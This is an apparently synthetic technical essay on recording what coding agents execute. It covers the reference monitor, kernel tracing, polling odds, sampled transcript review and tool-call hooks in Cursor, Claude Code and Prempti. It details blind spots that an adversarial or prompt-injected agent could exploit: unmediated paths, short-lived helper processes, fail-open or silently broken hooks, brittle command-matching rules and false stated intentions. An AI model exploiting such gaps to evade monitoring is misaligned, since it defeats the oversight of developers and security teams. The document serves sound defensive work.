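# Complete Mediation and Sampled Observation in Monitoring What Coding Agents Execute

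## What a complete record of an agent's actions would contain

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It runs commands, edits files and opens network connections, often on a developer's own machine and with that developer's permissions. People who rely on these agents need a record of what the agents did to trace a fault or find out whether data left the machine.

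Ways of making that record differ first in coverage. Complete mediation means that every action passes through the checking or recording point. Sampled observation means looking at only some moments, events or transcripts (the stored records of an agent's sessions) and inferring the rest. Operating-system researchers developed the idea of complete mediation in the 1970s for computers that many people shared. Most of their reasoning carries over, because an agent's commands run as ordinary programs on an ordinary operating system.

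### From tool call to system call

The language model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application around the model, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, carries out the request and returns the result.

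*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The agent program sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of these rounds. In Bolin's example, the call names a tool called "shell" and includes the directory to run in, a command that prints a README file, and an identifier that links the call to its output.

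The agent program then passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets command lines. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes an application that keeps one shell running across tool calls, so a working directory or variable set by one command still applies to the next. The same command text can therefore do different things at different points in a session, and an entry with only the text is ambiguous until someone reconstructs what came before it.

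The shell starts processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory for instructions and data. A computer typically has many processes but a single kernel. *Operating system interfaces*, a textbook chapter on the teaching system xv6, defines the kernel as a special program that provides services to running programs. A process requests a service by making a system call. On Linux, for example, the system call execve runs a new program, openat opens a file and connect opens a network connection. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but it needs the kernel to reach a file or a network.

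Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's test suite. The model emits one tool call containing the test command. The agent program passes the command to the shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner starts a helper process. The helper runs for 40 milliseconds, during which it reads one configuration file and opens one network connection (leaving aside the libraries that any program loads at startup). The test runner prints that all tests passed, the agent program returns this text to the model, and the model reports success.

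The helper may have harmlessly looked up a port number and contacted a test database, or it may have read a file of credentials and sent them to a stranger. In both cases, the transcript shows only one command and some lines about passing tests. Whether the two cases can be distinguished from a record depends on where along the path the recording is made.

| Place on the path | Recording method | What it can hold about the helper |
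|---|---|---|
| Text passing to and from the model | Transcript review | Nothing, unless the test output happens to mention it |
| Agent program, around the tool call | Tool-call hook or command wrapper | The test command that led to it |
| List of running processes, read at intervals | Polling | Its existence, if a reading falls within the 40 milliseconds |
| Boundary between process and kernel | System call interposition | Its requests to start, to open the file and to connect |
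| Inside the kernel, where the operation happens | Kernel hooks, including those that use eBPF | The same operations, as the kernel performs them |

A wrapper is code that runs before or after the command or function it encloses. Interposition means intercepting system calls on their way to the kernel. A kernel hook is a point inside the kernel where recording code runs as the operation takes place. eBPF is a Linux facility for running small verified programs at such points.

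A recorder placed in the libraries that programs use can miss system calls. Programs generally reach the kernel through thin library functions, as Arch Linux's manual page *syscalls(2)* explains, but they can also make system calls directly. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, adds that a misbehaving program can corrupt a library's state, including the recorder, because the program and the library share memory. The system call interface is already designed to isolate processes from one another, and monitoring there works even when the program is malicious.

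A record made at the kernel of the developer's machine would still miss some actions. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one form of code execution, on its own servers. For these tools, blocks in the response show what ran and what came back, and they are the user's only record. Codex can also use tools from MCP servers, separate programs that offer services to agents through a common protocol. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP tools must enforce their own limits. Anyone who wants a complete record must first list the ways the agent can act.

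### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The classic account of the properties a checking point needs comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Anderson reported that existing systems could not support this safely, because their designers had assumed that any apparent violation was an accident and had built controls to contain accidents.

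The study's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. It must have three properties. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. It must always be invoked. If a system suspends the check for some group of programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must satisfy the same requirements. Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise no one can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

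Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware check that confined each user's program to its own area of memory resembled a reference monitor, but the operating system switched it off while performing input and output for the user, so it was not always invoked. The operating system itself could also be considered the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify.

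In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second property its current name, complete mediation. It is one of their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the rule covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. A system that stores the result of an earlier check to save time must update it when permissions change. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

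That last requirement is difficult to meet for coding agents. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the helper's request to open a file reaches the kernel with the same user identity as a request from the developer's text editor. To attribute the request to the agent, a recorder must trace process lineage, the tree of parent and child processes, from the helper back through the test runner and the shell. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for binding agents to commitments, defines the agent as the model, the code that drives the model, and every process that either of them starts, which includes the helper. The paper also states explicitly that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act.

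A claim of completeness therefore depends on a list of paths, and that list can be wrong. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a kernel-level gateway for agents' tool calls, claimed to mediate all 123 paths from agent to system. Its author later rebuilt the test to enumerate the paths on a running system, found that 43 of 59 were mediated, and withdrew the claim. Mediation did hold for the tool-call interface, but six paths at the system call level remained open.

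### Recording instead of refusing

Anderson, like Saltzer and Schroeder, was writing about access control, where the mechanism decides whether to allow an operation. A recorder doesn't make that decision, which removes one serious difficulty but creates others.

A recorder removes the need to judge an action before it runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts an agent's system calls and evaluates them before the kernel executes them, so a refused operation never takes effect. Such a system has to decide immediately. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only release or refuse an action must judge it from the events up to that moment, although whether the action was legitimate often depends on where its inputs came from and what the user intended. The monitor will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. With a recorder, someone can judge the helper's network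 connection a week later, after reviewing the whole session.

A recorder also has a narrower requirement than a reference monitor. Bates, Butler and Moyer, in *The Case for Provenance as a First Class Citizen*, call this narrower requirement complete observation and treat it as a subset of complete mediation. (Provenance here means the recorded history of how data and processes came to be as they are.) They placed 170 recording hooks in the Linux kernel, each directly after one of its security hooks, to record whatever the security policy had permitted. An attempt that the policy refuses therefore never reaches the recording hook, though an investigator may want to know about it, for example if it was an attempt to read a credentials file.

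A failure in a recorder is much harder to notice than one in an access control system. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access by default, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a wrongful refusal, and somebody complains. When a recorder misses a helper, the helper still runs, the tests still pass, and the log looks the same as if there had been no helper.

A record also has to support conclusions about past events. In their paper on *Hi-Fi*, a provenance recorder for Linux, Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) said this requires fidelity, meaning that the record is complete and faithful to actual events. A missing entry can make it impossible to trace an outgoing connection back to its cause, and a false entry can make the wrong process look responsible. They derived fidelity from Anderson's three properties. Complete mediation ensures that every real event appears,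 tamper-proofing keeps out false entries, and a collector simple enough to verify gives grounds for believing that the other two properties hold.

Hi-Fi's log gives a fair idea of what a single entry should contain. When a user starts a build, it records the type of action, the actor, the exact file executed (identified by its number within a filesystem, which a reader can later translate into a file name), the arguments and the environment variables. An equivalent record for the helper would have three linked entries for the start of the program with its parent, the opening of a specific file, and the connection to a specific address. Each entry would also need the time and the outcome, since Hi-Fi's hooks run just before an access takes place.

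Even so, Pohly and colleagues found limits in both of the lower layers. Intercepting system calls misses actions that the kernel starts on its own, such as launching the interpreter for a script, because the kernel does not make system calls. Hooks inside the kernel catch these actions. But once a program maps a file into its memory, it can read and write the contents without involving the kernel again, so the hooks miss those reads and writes. Hi-Fi records the mapping and treats data as having flowed wherever it could have. Its list of events is therefore complete, though its account of what data moved is a cautious guess.

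Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful on the whole that a good record could replace prevention, an idea they called "compromise recording". Their illustration is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but the damage to the cabinet will be obvious. A break-in on a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including any internal record of it. They thought a note of each file's last use might still help reveal a break-in, provided that it was tamper-proof and that the system reported it to the file's owner.

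### Captured, accurate, kept, read

Saltzer and Schroeder's two provisos also cover what happens to an entry after it is recorded. Together with fidelity, they give four questions to ask about any logging arrangement: whether it captured the action, whether the entry is accurate, whether anyone or anything later lost or altered the entry, and whether anybody read it. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another.

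Whether a record captures the 40-millisecond helper depends largely on where the recorder sits on the path. The record must also be accurate. An entry might show that the helper opened "config.json", but a relative name identifies a file only in combination with the working directory at that instant. Developers of recording systems have tended to overstate how complete and accurate their records are. *ProvMark* (2019), a benchmark for provenance recorders, lists seven such systems and remarks that descriptions of them often promise a complete and accurate picture of system activity.

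Keeping the entry is hard, partly because agents discard their own history. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands for what went before, a process Bolin calls compaction. Part of the replacement is encrypted, and the user can't read it. The conversation the model is working from is therefore a poor record, and someone has to store the full transcript separately. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also generates audit records at compaction itself, and when an agent consolidates its memory or rolls back to an earlier state, on the ground that a log of tool calls alone misses faults that enter at those points. Someone may also alter the record deliberately. Bates, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, describe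 provenance as "a ripe attack vector" whose integrity needs a guarantee before anyone uses it.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that finer records also cost more to store and expose more private data. It adds that a chronological log can show what happened without showing why, such as whether something in the agent's memory influenced a tool call. The entry for the helper's connection will not show what the connection was for.

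Organisations that combine complete recording with sampling most often do so by recording every session and reading only some of them. Suppose that an organisation records 1,000 agent sessions in full and its reviewers read ten, picked at random. If a helper sent out a credential in one session, the chance that a reviewer opens that session is 1 in 100. If the same thing happened in fifty sessions, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 40 percent. Sampled review is therefore reasonably good at finding repeated behaviour but will usually miss a single event. The complete record is still useful, because if the stolen credential is used a month later, an investigator can search all 1,000 sessions for it. If the organisation had recorded only ten sessions, the relevant one would probably be missing.

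A complete record would contain too many events to review without some selection. In one test of AgentSight, a kernel-level tracer for agents, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced 521 events from a single attack to 37 before handing them to a second model for review. An error in any such reduction can hide an event from the reader even though the recorder captured it.

### Honest, misled and adverse agents

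How strict one should be about these questions depends on what one assumes about the agent. The mildest assumption is that it honestly tries to do the task but sometimes runs the wrong command. Its transcript is then good evidence of what it attempted, and gaps in the log have no tendency to coincide with the damage. The log should include plenty of context, because its main use is diagnosis. It can even be stored in a directory that the agent can write to, at the risk that a careless cleanup command deletes it. This assumption is close to the benign environment for which, Anderson found, the commercial systems of 1972 were designed. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that features for preventing mistakes were useful, but declined to call them security.

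A second possibility is that the agent has read hostile text. Coding agents read web pages, documentation and other people's code, any of which may contain instructions planted by a stranger. In this case the log needs to include the agent's inputs as well as its actions. If a paragraph in a README led the agent to install the helper, the transcript may well contain that paragraph, but a kernel-level record of the helper's connection does not. The agent's own summary of its work also becomes much less reliable, because the planted text may have influenced it too.

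Instructing the agent to log what it does is also not enough. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats agents as operating systems, explains that a rule in the prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control, and that data can override it. The same reasoning applies to a rule about logging. The recorder should therefore run outside the model, and the log should be stored where no command the agent can run will reach it, because an attacker who plants hostile text may also target the log.

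The strongest assumption is that the agent is adversarial and takes the recorder into account when choosing its actions. Partial coverage is then worth much less than its percentage suggests. A log that covers 43 of 59 paths would catch most of an honest agent's mistakes if those were spread evenly over the paths, but an adversarial agent that knows the other 16 can use only those. All of Anderson's requirements then apply in full, both to the recording point and to the log's storage.

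Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this assumption in *ClawLess*, a framework for confining agents, and divide it in two. Their Assumption of Capabilities is that agents can mount sophisticated attacks against any security mechanism. Their Assumption of Maliciousness is that "AI agents will eventually be lured to become malicious." The word "lured" implies that the adverse agent is a later stage of the misled one. On this view, an agent that keeps reading unfiltered text will sooner or later read something that makes it malicious. ClawLess therefore treats the agent, all the software around it inside its container, and any script it downloads or writes as untrusted. The helper process would be untrusted whatever it was doing.

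The two assumptions are hard to reconcile with any finished design, because an agent that can attack every mechanism can attack the one that monitors it. Lu and colleagues assume that their own trusted layer, which includes a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one, has no vulnerabilities. They concede that no such software exists, and aim to come close by keeping the trusted code small and its privileges few, which treats Anderson's third property as a matter of degree. Their formal verification covers the policies but not the layer below, so confidence that this layer enforces the policies or records events accurately still depends on the quality of ordinary code.

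## Polling the process table

The simplest recorder that could detect the 40-millisecond helper is a poller. It reads the operating system's list of running processes, waits, reads the list again and reports the differences. If a process is in the new list but not the previous one, the poller reports that it started. It misses any process that starts and ends between two readings, because that process is in neither list. A poller can read the list of open network connections in the same way. Velociraptor, a tool for monitoring fleets of computers, has a more general poller, a plugin that runs any query periodically and outputs what has changed since the last run.

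### Snapshots and events in osquery

The monitoring tool osquery offers both polling and event recording. It presents the state of a computer as database tables that an administrator can query, and most of these tables are snapshots that osquery takes at the moment of the query. Its documentation calls this kind of reading "lossy" and gives the example of the `processes` table, which it says will never include a program that runs for a fraction of a moment. That slightly overstates the problem, since a query could occur while the program is running.

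For the `process_events` table, osquery instead receives a notice from the operating system whenever a program starts, stores it in a local database and returns the stored rows when someone queries the table. A query once a minute then returns every start in that minute, including the helper's. On Linux, the notices come from the kernel's Audit system, and a similar table uses eBPF. On recent versions of macOS, a third table uses Apple's EndpointSecurity.

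Event tables can also fail. They need extra configuration, and according to osquery, on a Mac without the Full Disk Access permission it runs normally but its process event table stays empty. With the Audit system, network events need another setting because they can put considerable load on the machine. When more than 4,096 records are waiting, osquery slows its reading, and the kernel may start to drop records. osquery also stores events only while it is running, and by default it deletes them after a day. A snapshot table avoids these problems, but it misses short-lived processes even when it is working correctly, at a rate that can be calculated.

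### The chance of catching a short process

Suppose that a poller takes an instantaneous reading every T seconds, and that a process lives for L seconds. If the process starts at a random point in the polling cycle, the wait until the next reading is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The reading catches the process if the wait is shorter than L. When L is less than T, this happens with probability L/T, and when L is at least T, it always happens. The chance is therefore

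P = min(1, L/T).

With one reading a second, the chance of catching the 40-millisecond helper is 0.04/1, or 4 percent. If its network connection is open for only 10 of those milliseconds, the chance of catching the connection is 1 percent. The polling interval matters just as much. The process monitor in *denet, A lightweight command-line tool for process monitoring in benchmarking and beyond* (2025) reads every 100 milliseconds during a program's first second, then slows down, reaching one reading a second after ten seconds. It would have a 40 percent chance of catching the helper if a test suite started it immediately, but only a 4 percent chance if the suite started it a minute later.

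Wong and Chen (2026) tested a poller directly on Linux in their paper on *ExecWeave*, a tool that records agents' activity. Their test program waited a random time, started a short-lived child process and opened a network connection. It kept its own record of the child, so they knew what the poller should have found. They ran each combination of child lifetime and polling interval 30 times. The table compares some of their results with the formula's predictions.

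| Median measured lifetime | Polling interval | Predicted by L/T | Caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 (60%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 (0%) |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 (57%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 (70%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 (43%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 (100%) |

With only 30 runs each, most of these differences could be due to chance. The shortfall at 20 milliseconds is probably real, because the prediction lies outside the 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 75 percent. Wong and Chen point out that scheduling delays can make the actual gap between the poller's readings longer than the configured one. A few milliseconds of delay matter much more at an interval of 20 milliseconds than at 500.

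Suppose the test suite starts 100 helpers. At one reading a second, the poller catches four of them on average. The chance that it misses all of them is 0.96 to the power of 100, or just under 2 percent. The poller therefore has about a 98 percent chance of detecting that the suite starts helpers, but only a 4 percent chance of catching a particular helper that someone wants to investigate.

The 98 percent figure depends on the helpers starting at independent points in the polling cycle. If the test runner starts a helper exactly once a second, all 100 start at the same point in the cycle. The poller then has a 4 percent chance of catching all of them and a 96 percent chance of catching none. The average number caught is still four, but the chance of catching at least one falls from 98 percent to 4 percent.

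In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran into this with a Windows poller they built to find AI agents that an organisation has not approved. One of their test agents contacted its model every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. The poller also scanned at regular intervals. It detected this agent in three of five runs from an ordinary user account and in none of five as administrator. The result depended on whether the third scan began before or after the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the run, and not on the account's privileges.

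They then scanned the same agent 40 times at random intervals of 4 to 11 seconds. The agent was connected during 18 scans, close to the half expected from its schedule, and the detector reported it in 15. Scanning at random intervals therefore catches an agent that keeps a regular schedule but isn't trying to evade detection. It also makes the next scan hard for an adversarial agent to predict, although it would still miss most short-lived processes.

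### How long agents' commands run

The 40-millisecond figure is invented but realistic. *Colony Graphs*, Gregg's 2014 comparison of snapshots and tracing on servers, shows a trace in which one small text-processing command lasted 42 milliseconds. Published measurements for coding agents mostly describe tool calls, each of which may start many processes or none.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of tool calls, about 430,000 from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The median call took 0.3 seconds, and one in ten took more than 13.6 seconds. If a process lasts exactly as long as its call, a poller that reads the process table once a second has a 30 percent chance of seeing the process for a median call and is certain to see those for the longest tenth. But the median includes file reads and edits, which an agent program can perform without starting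 a new process.

Codex logs give a cleaner measure of how long commands run, because they separate execution time from time spent on things like waiting for approval. The 184,000 calls to its main command tool took 33.8 hours to execute in total, an average of 0.66 seconds each. The formula gives a poller a 66 percent chance of seeing a process of that length, but the average chance across all commands is lower, because a few long commands raise the mean duration while the chance of seeing each one can't exceed 100 percent. Some commands also keep running after the call that started them ends, and Codex has a separate tool for waiting on them.

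Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks and found longer times. Shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds, with test runs taking up the largest share. One reading a second would catch nearly any process that lasted that long. But neither study measured how long the individual processes inside a command lived, such as the helper. Gregg found a server health check that ran for 2.4 seconds and started 500 processes. A poller reading once a second would be certain to catch the check but would miss nearly everything it started. The same is likely when an agent runs a test suite, so the original 4 percent still applies to the helper even though the command above it is easy to catch.

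### Reading a random share of transcripts

Similar arithmetic applies to sampled transcript review, which Anthropic uses. Suppose reviewers read each transcript with probability f, and k transcripts contain something they would recognise as bad. The chance that they miss all k is (1 − f)^k. If they read 1 percent of transcripts, the chance of missing every bad one falls below 5 percent only when there are about 300 of them.

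Sampling is much better at measuring common behaviour than at detecting rare events. Suppose that agents skip the tests in 20 percent of 100,000 sessions, and that reviewers read 400 sessions at random. Their estimate will usually fall between 16 and 24 percent, and it would be about as accurate if there were a million sessions. But if the reviewers find no stolen credentials in those 400 sessions, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.75 percent of all sessions, or 750 of the 100,000, involve such a theft.

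Polling is also more likely to catch long processes, a bias that choosing transcripts at random does not have. In the Claude Code data that Zhu and colleagues collected, calls of under a second make up 70 percent of all calls but less than 1 percent of the total time spent in tools. Calls longer than a minute make up 4.9 percent of calls but 92 percent of the time, partly because some of them wait for a person to answer a question. If calls never overlapped, a reading at a random moment of tool activity would land in one of these long calls about nine times in ten. An estimate of what agents usually do based on such readings would be badly distorted unless it corrected for duration.

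### What a successful reading leaves out

If a reading does land within the helper's 40 milliseconds, the poller can record the helper's name, command line, parent and any connection open at that instant. If the helper has already read and closed the configuration file, that file no longer appears in its list of open files. If it has already closed its connection, the poller may have no way to tell that it made one. A single reading also cannot establish the order of events, which matters because the helper could have sent out the contents of a credentials file only if it read the file before its last connection closed.

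Establishing that the agent caused the helper to run is even harder. The poller can record the helper's parent, but if that parent has exited, the operating system assigns the helper a new one, and the link to the agent is lost. A scan is also less likely to find two things at once than either one alone. The detector that Canale and Soulis built reports a probable agent when a process has both a connection to a model and a running shell beneath it. In the 40 random scans, it found the connection 15 times but both together only 4 times.

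Even while a connection is open, the detector may be unable to tell which service it leads to. Several model providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses are shared with unrelated services. The detector therefore relies on the computer's cache of recently resolved names, where entries expire. In one experiment, twelve agents each held a connection open for six minutes, and after 295 seconds the detector could no longer attribute any of the connections.

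Missed processes can also lead to false entries. ExecWeave has an optional component that links a tool call to a process if exactly one observed process fits the command. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a synthetic record and left a lookalike, the component could link the call to the lookalike. Someone reading the finished record would have seen a plausible link and no sign that a process was missing.

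### Inventory and checks on other recorders

Infrequent polling uses little processor time. A scan by the Windows detector took 154 milliseconds, so running it hourly uses less than ten seconds of processor time a day. But a poller would need 25 readings a second to be certain of catching the helper, and listing the processes and connections on that workstation took about 25 milliseconds, so it would spend more than half its time reading. ExecWeave's collector, which combines polling with file monitoring, added 62 percent to the running time of the longest workload that Wong and Chen tested and 409 percent to the shortest.

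A poller also needs no kernel privileges. An ordinary user can list processes, though often without details of other users' processes. Kernel tracing generally requires much higher privileges. Even *pidpersec.bt*, a simple eBPF script that counts new processes, works only for the root user, according to its page in Ubuntu Manpages.

These properties make polling suitable for inventory, which aims to find out which agents are in use at all. An agent program runs for far longer than most of the commands it starts. The tasks in AgentCgroup took a median of 8.1 minutes, so polling once a minute would catch an agent working on a task of that length, while polling once an hour would catch it about 14 percent of the time. The Windows detector runs hourly but also checks installed software and configuration files, which are still there when the agent isn't running. On one author's workstation, its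 findings matched a separate inventory script on all nine tools. It missed a home-made agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan, and another inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows whose processes don't appear in the Windows process list. Faster polling would help with the five-second agent, but detecting the other would require a poller inside the virtual machine.

A poller can also check that another recorder is running. A recorder should run continuously, so if it stops, it will be missing from the next reading. But a recorder can be running and still record nothing, as on the Mac with the permanently empty event table. osquery advises administrators to trigger an event and confirm that the count of recorded events is no longer zero. Ordinary polling can repeat this kind of test continually, because any process it catches that started after the recorder should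 also have an entry in the event log. If the recorder were losing all of the test suite's helpers, a poller that catches 4 percent of them would have a 98 percent chance of exposing the fault within 100 helpers, provided that the helpers start independently. If the recorder lost only one helper, the poller would probably have missed it too.

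## Tool-call hooks and command wrappers: Cursor at Elastic, and Prempti

A wrapper avoids the timing problem of polling because it runs whenever something passes through it. Whether it catches the 40-millisecond helper depends on whether the helper passes through it, not on how long the helper runs.

A wrapper that records an agent's commands can go in three places. The first is the agent program, which can run a script, called a hook, before or after each tool call. The second is the search path, the ordered list of directories where a shell looks for commands. If a substitute comes before the real command in that list, the shell runs the substitute, which can log the command and then run the original. The third is inside the process, where a substitute library can record each call to open a file or a connection before passing it on.

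### Elastic's record of what Cursor does

Elastic, which makes search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It then realised it had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* (2026) describes the recorder its security team built.

The recorder is a script of about 280 lines. Cursor runs it on 13 kinds of event, including session starts, shell commands, file reads, file edits and calls to MCP servers. Cursor passes the script a description of each event, and the script adds one line to a log file on the developer's machine. Elastic's own monitoring program, which was already on every machine, copies the lines to a central database.

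Elastic tried the script on one laptop for about six weeks and deployed it across the company in May 2026. Over the next two months it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. These events came from a smaller number of tool calls, because one call can produce several events. A successful shell command, for example, triggers one hook before it runs, another afterwards, and a general hook that runs after any tool.

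Each line gives the time, the user's name and email address, the machine, the model, a session identifier and whether the agent ran in the editor or from the command line. Depending on the event, it may also include the tool, the command, the file path, the MCP server and the duration. The first version of the script stored the user's identity and Cursor's original description of the event. The layout of that description varied between events, which made it very hard to search, so Elastic had the script copy the most useful items into fixed fields.

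With those fields, the security team can list every command an agent ran on a given machine, or find commands that download a script and immediately run it. It can also see which MCP servers people use, which Elastic had previously listed from what employees remembered to mention. The log contained more than 300 servers, 86 percent of which had only one or two users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which nobody at Elastic had expected.

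Another query finds agents that read credential files. Agents constantly read files containing connection settings, so a single match means little. Elastic gives the example of a machine that normally shows about four such reads a day. Twenty in an hour from outside the project's directory would be worth investigating. Elastic also warns that a query returns at most 1,000 rows unless the analyst raises the limit, so a result of exactly 1,000 rows is probably missing some matches, even if the log is complete.

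The credential query has a larger gap because it searches the file path field, which is empty in Elastic's sample entry for a shell command. If an agent printed a key file with a shell command, the file's name would appear only in the text of the command, and the query would miss it. If the agent started a program that read the file, the name might not appear anywhere in the log.

Elastic says that the log lacks the user's prompt and the model's reasoning, so an agent that had followed planted instructions would show up only through its actions. This is partly Elastic's choice, since Cursor's current documentation, *Hooks*, lists hooks that receive the prompt, the agent's replies and its reasoning. Elastic decided not to collect prompts, model responses or file contents, told employees so before the deployment, and restricted access to a small team. But the script also stores Cursor's original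 description of each event, which for a file read includes the whole file. Elastic can therefore keep its promise only if the script removes the file contents before storing the description.

### Prempti and the declared tool call

Falco is an open-source security monitor that checks events on a computer against a set of rules. In *Introducing Prempti* (May 2026), Grasso announced Prempti, an experimental project that applies such rules to Claude Code's tool calls. A hook fires before each call and sends the details to Falco, which decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. In monitor mode, Prempti logs the decision but lets every call proceed. Prempti needs no administrator rights or kernel changes.

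Grasso states that Prempti intercepts tool calls "as declared by the agent" and not the system calls that follow. If an agent writes a malicious program in C, compiles it and runs it, Prempti intercepts the commands that compile and start the program but does not observe what the program then does. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel instrumentation for monitoring that behavior. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* adds that coverage is strongest for structured tools such as reading and editing, where the request names the file.

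Even the declared command can be hard to search, because the same shell command can be written in several ways. Grasso's post includes a rule against piping text into a shell, and the rule matches a vertical bar followed by a space and the name of a shell. Eight days later CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published a version that also matches commands without the space. Elastic's query for downloaded scripts still requires the space.

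If the developer from the earlier example runs the test suite under either system, the log records the test command and its session. Elastic's script adds more entries when the command finishes, and the description Cursor passes to it then includes the output, such as "All tests passed" in the sample from Cursor's documentation. Neither log records the helper's file read or network connection.

The recorded command may also differ from the one that ran, because hooks can change a tool call. Cursor's documentation shows a hook replacing one installation command with another. OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, says that Codex starts all the hooks for an event at the same time, so a logging hook receives the original command even if another hook rewrites it. Mistral's *Hooks* describes a remedy in the company's Vibe Code agent, where hooks that fire after a tool has run receive the rewritten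 command. A log entry made before the tool runs is safest to read as an attempt, since the user may still refuse the call.

### Session identity and intent

Hooks are valuable mainly for what they record about the agent. The agent and the developer share an account, but only the agent program fires a hook, so a hook's log entry shows that the command came from the agent.

The entry can also show which part of the agent's work the command belonged to. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists identifiers for the session, the user prompt that Claude Code is working on and the individual tool call. If a subagent (a second agent that the first starts for part of a task) makes the call, the hook also receives an identifier for the subagent. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace the test command back to the request that led to it. The kernel doesn't track the agent's sessions or prompts,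 so a record made there has to get this information from somewhere else.

Hooks can also record an agent's stated intentions. In Anthropic's sample tool call, the command `npm test` comes with the description "Run test suite". Such a description helps explain an honest agent's mistake, but a misled or adversarial agent may give a false one.

These identifiers have gaps. According to GitHub, its Copilot agent fires hooks when most kinds of subagent start and stop, but not for the built-in general-purpose one. In Codex, a subagent's hooks carry its parent's session identifier. A hook that fires before a command runs can't record the process ID that a kernel-level log would use, because the process doesn't exist yet, so matching the two records takes further work.

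### When a hook fails

Cursor waits for the hook's response before running a shell command, making an MCP call or reading a file, so a faulty logging script could halt the agent. To prevent this, Elastic's script approves the action as soon as it has read the event, then writes to the log. If the write fails, the developer can keep working, but that event is missing from the log.

Cursor makes the same choice by default. If a hook crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer, the action goes ahead, which engineers call failing open. The alternative, failing closed, blocks the action. Vendors differ in their treatment of hooks that run a script before a tool call:

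| Agent | If the script crashes | If it times out | Setting that blocks the action instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Action proceeds | Action proceeds | `failClosed` |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Action proceeds, except in some Windows setups | Same, after 600 seconds by default | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Action blocked | Action proceeds, after 30 seconds by default | None for timeouts |
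| Vibe Code (Mistral) | Action proceeds with a warning | Same, after 60 seconds by default | `strict` |

GitHub applies its timeout rule even to hooks that administrators install as policy, so that a slow hook doesn't silently block work. Anthropic warns that if someone mistypes the path to a hook's script, the hook never runs and the action proceeds. Claude Code shows an error in the transcript, but someone has to see it to correct the path.

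Cisco's *Fail modes*, in the documentation for its security tool DefenseClaw, recommends failing open on developers' laptops and machines that build software, and failing closed on regulated systems that several customers share, where no inspection may be missed. Failing closed stops the agent from working whenever any part of the monitoring is down, even during a brief restart. A recorder that fails closed must also write the entry before approving the action, the reverse of Elastic's order.

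A setting that fails closed helps only if the agent program tries to run the hook. Elastic's deployment ran into two problems with this. Cursor splits script paths at spaces, so a script in a directory with a space in its name silently failed to run. Cursor also read its hook settings only at startup. Because developers had not restarted the editor, no events arrived, even though Elastic's deployment tools reported success everywhere. According to its current documentation, Cursor reloads the settings automatically, but developers may still need to restart it if hooks don't load.

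Users have reported similar failures on Cursor's support forum. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a user found that no hooks ran and that Cursor made an edit that a hook set to fail closed should have blocked. A reply in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* traced another Windows fault to an invisible marker at the start of the data Cursor sent. The hook script couldn't read the data and its error handling returned "allow", so Cursor received what appeared to be a valid approval.

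### Actions that fire no hook

Some actions fire no hook even when Cursor works as intended. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment where hooks do not run, so a hook-based log has no entry for any file the agent reads in those first turns. For a time, cloud agents also ignored hooks that worked locally. A reply in *Project-level hooks and root-level hooks no longer work in Cloud Agents* confirmed that this was a bug.

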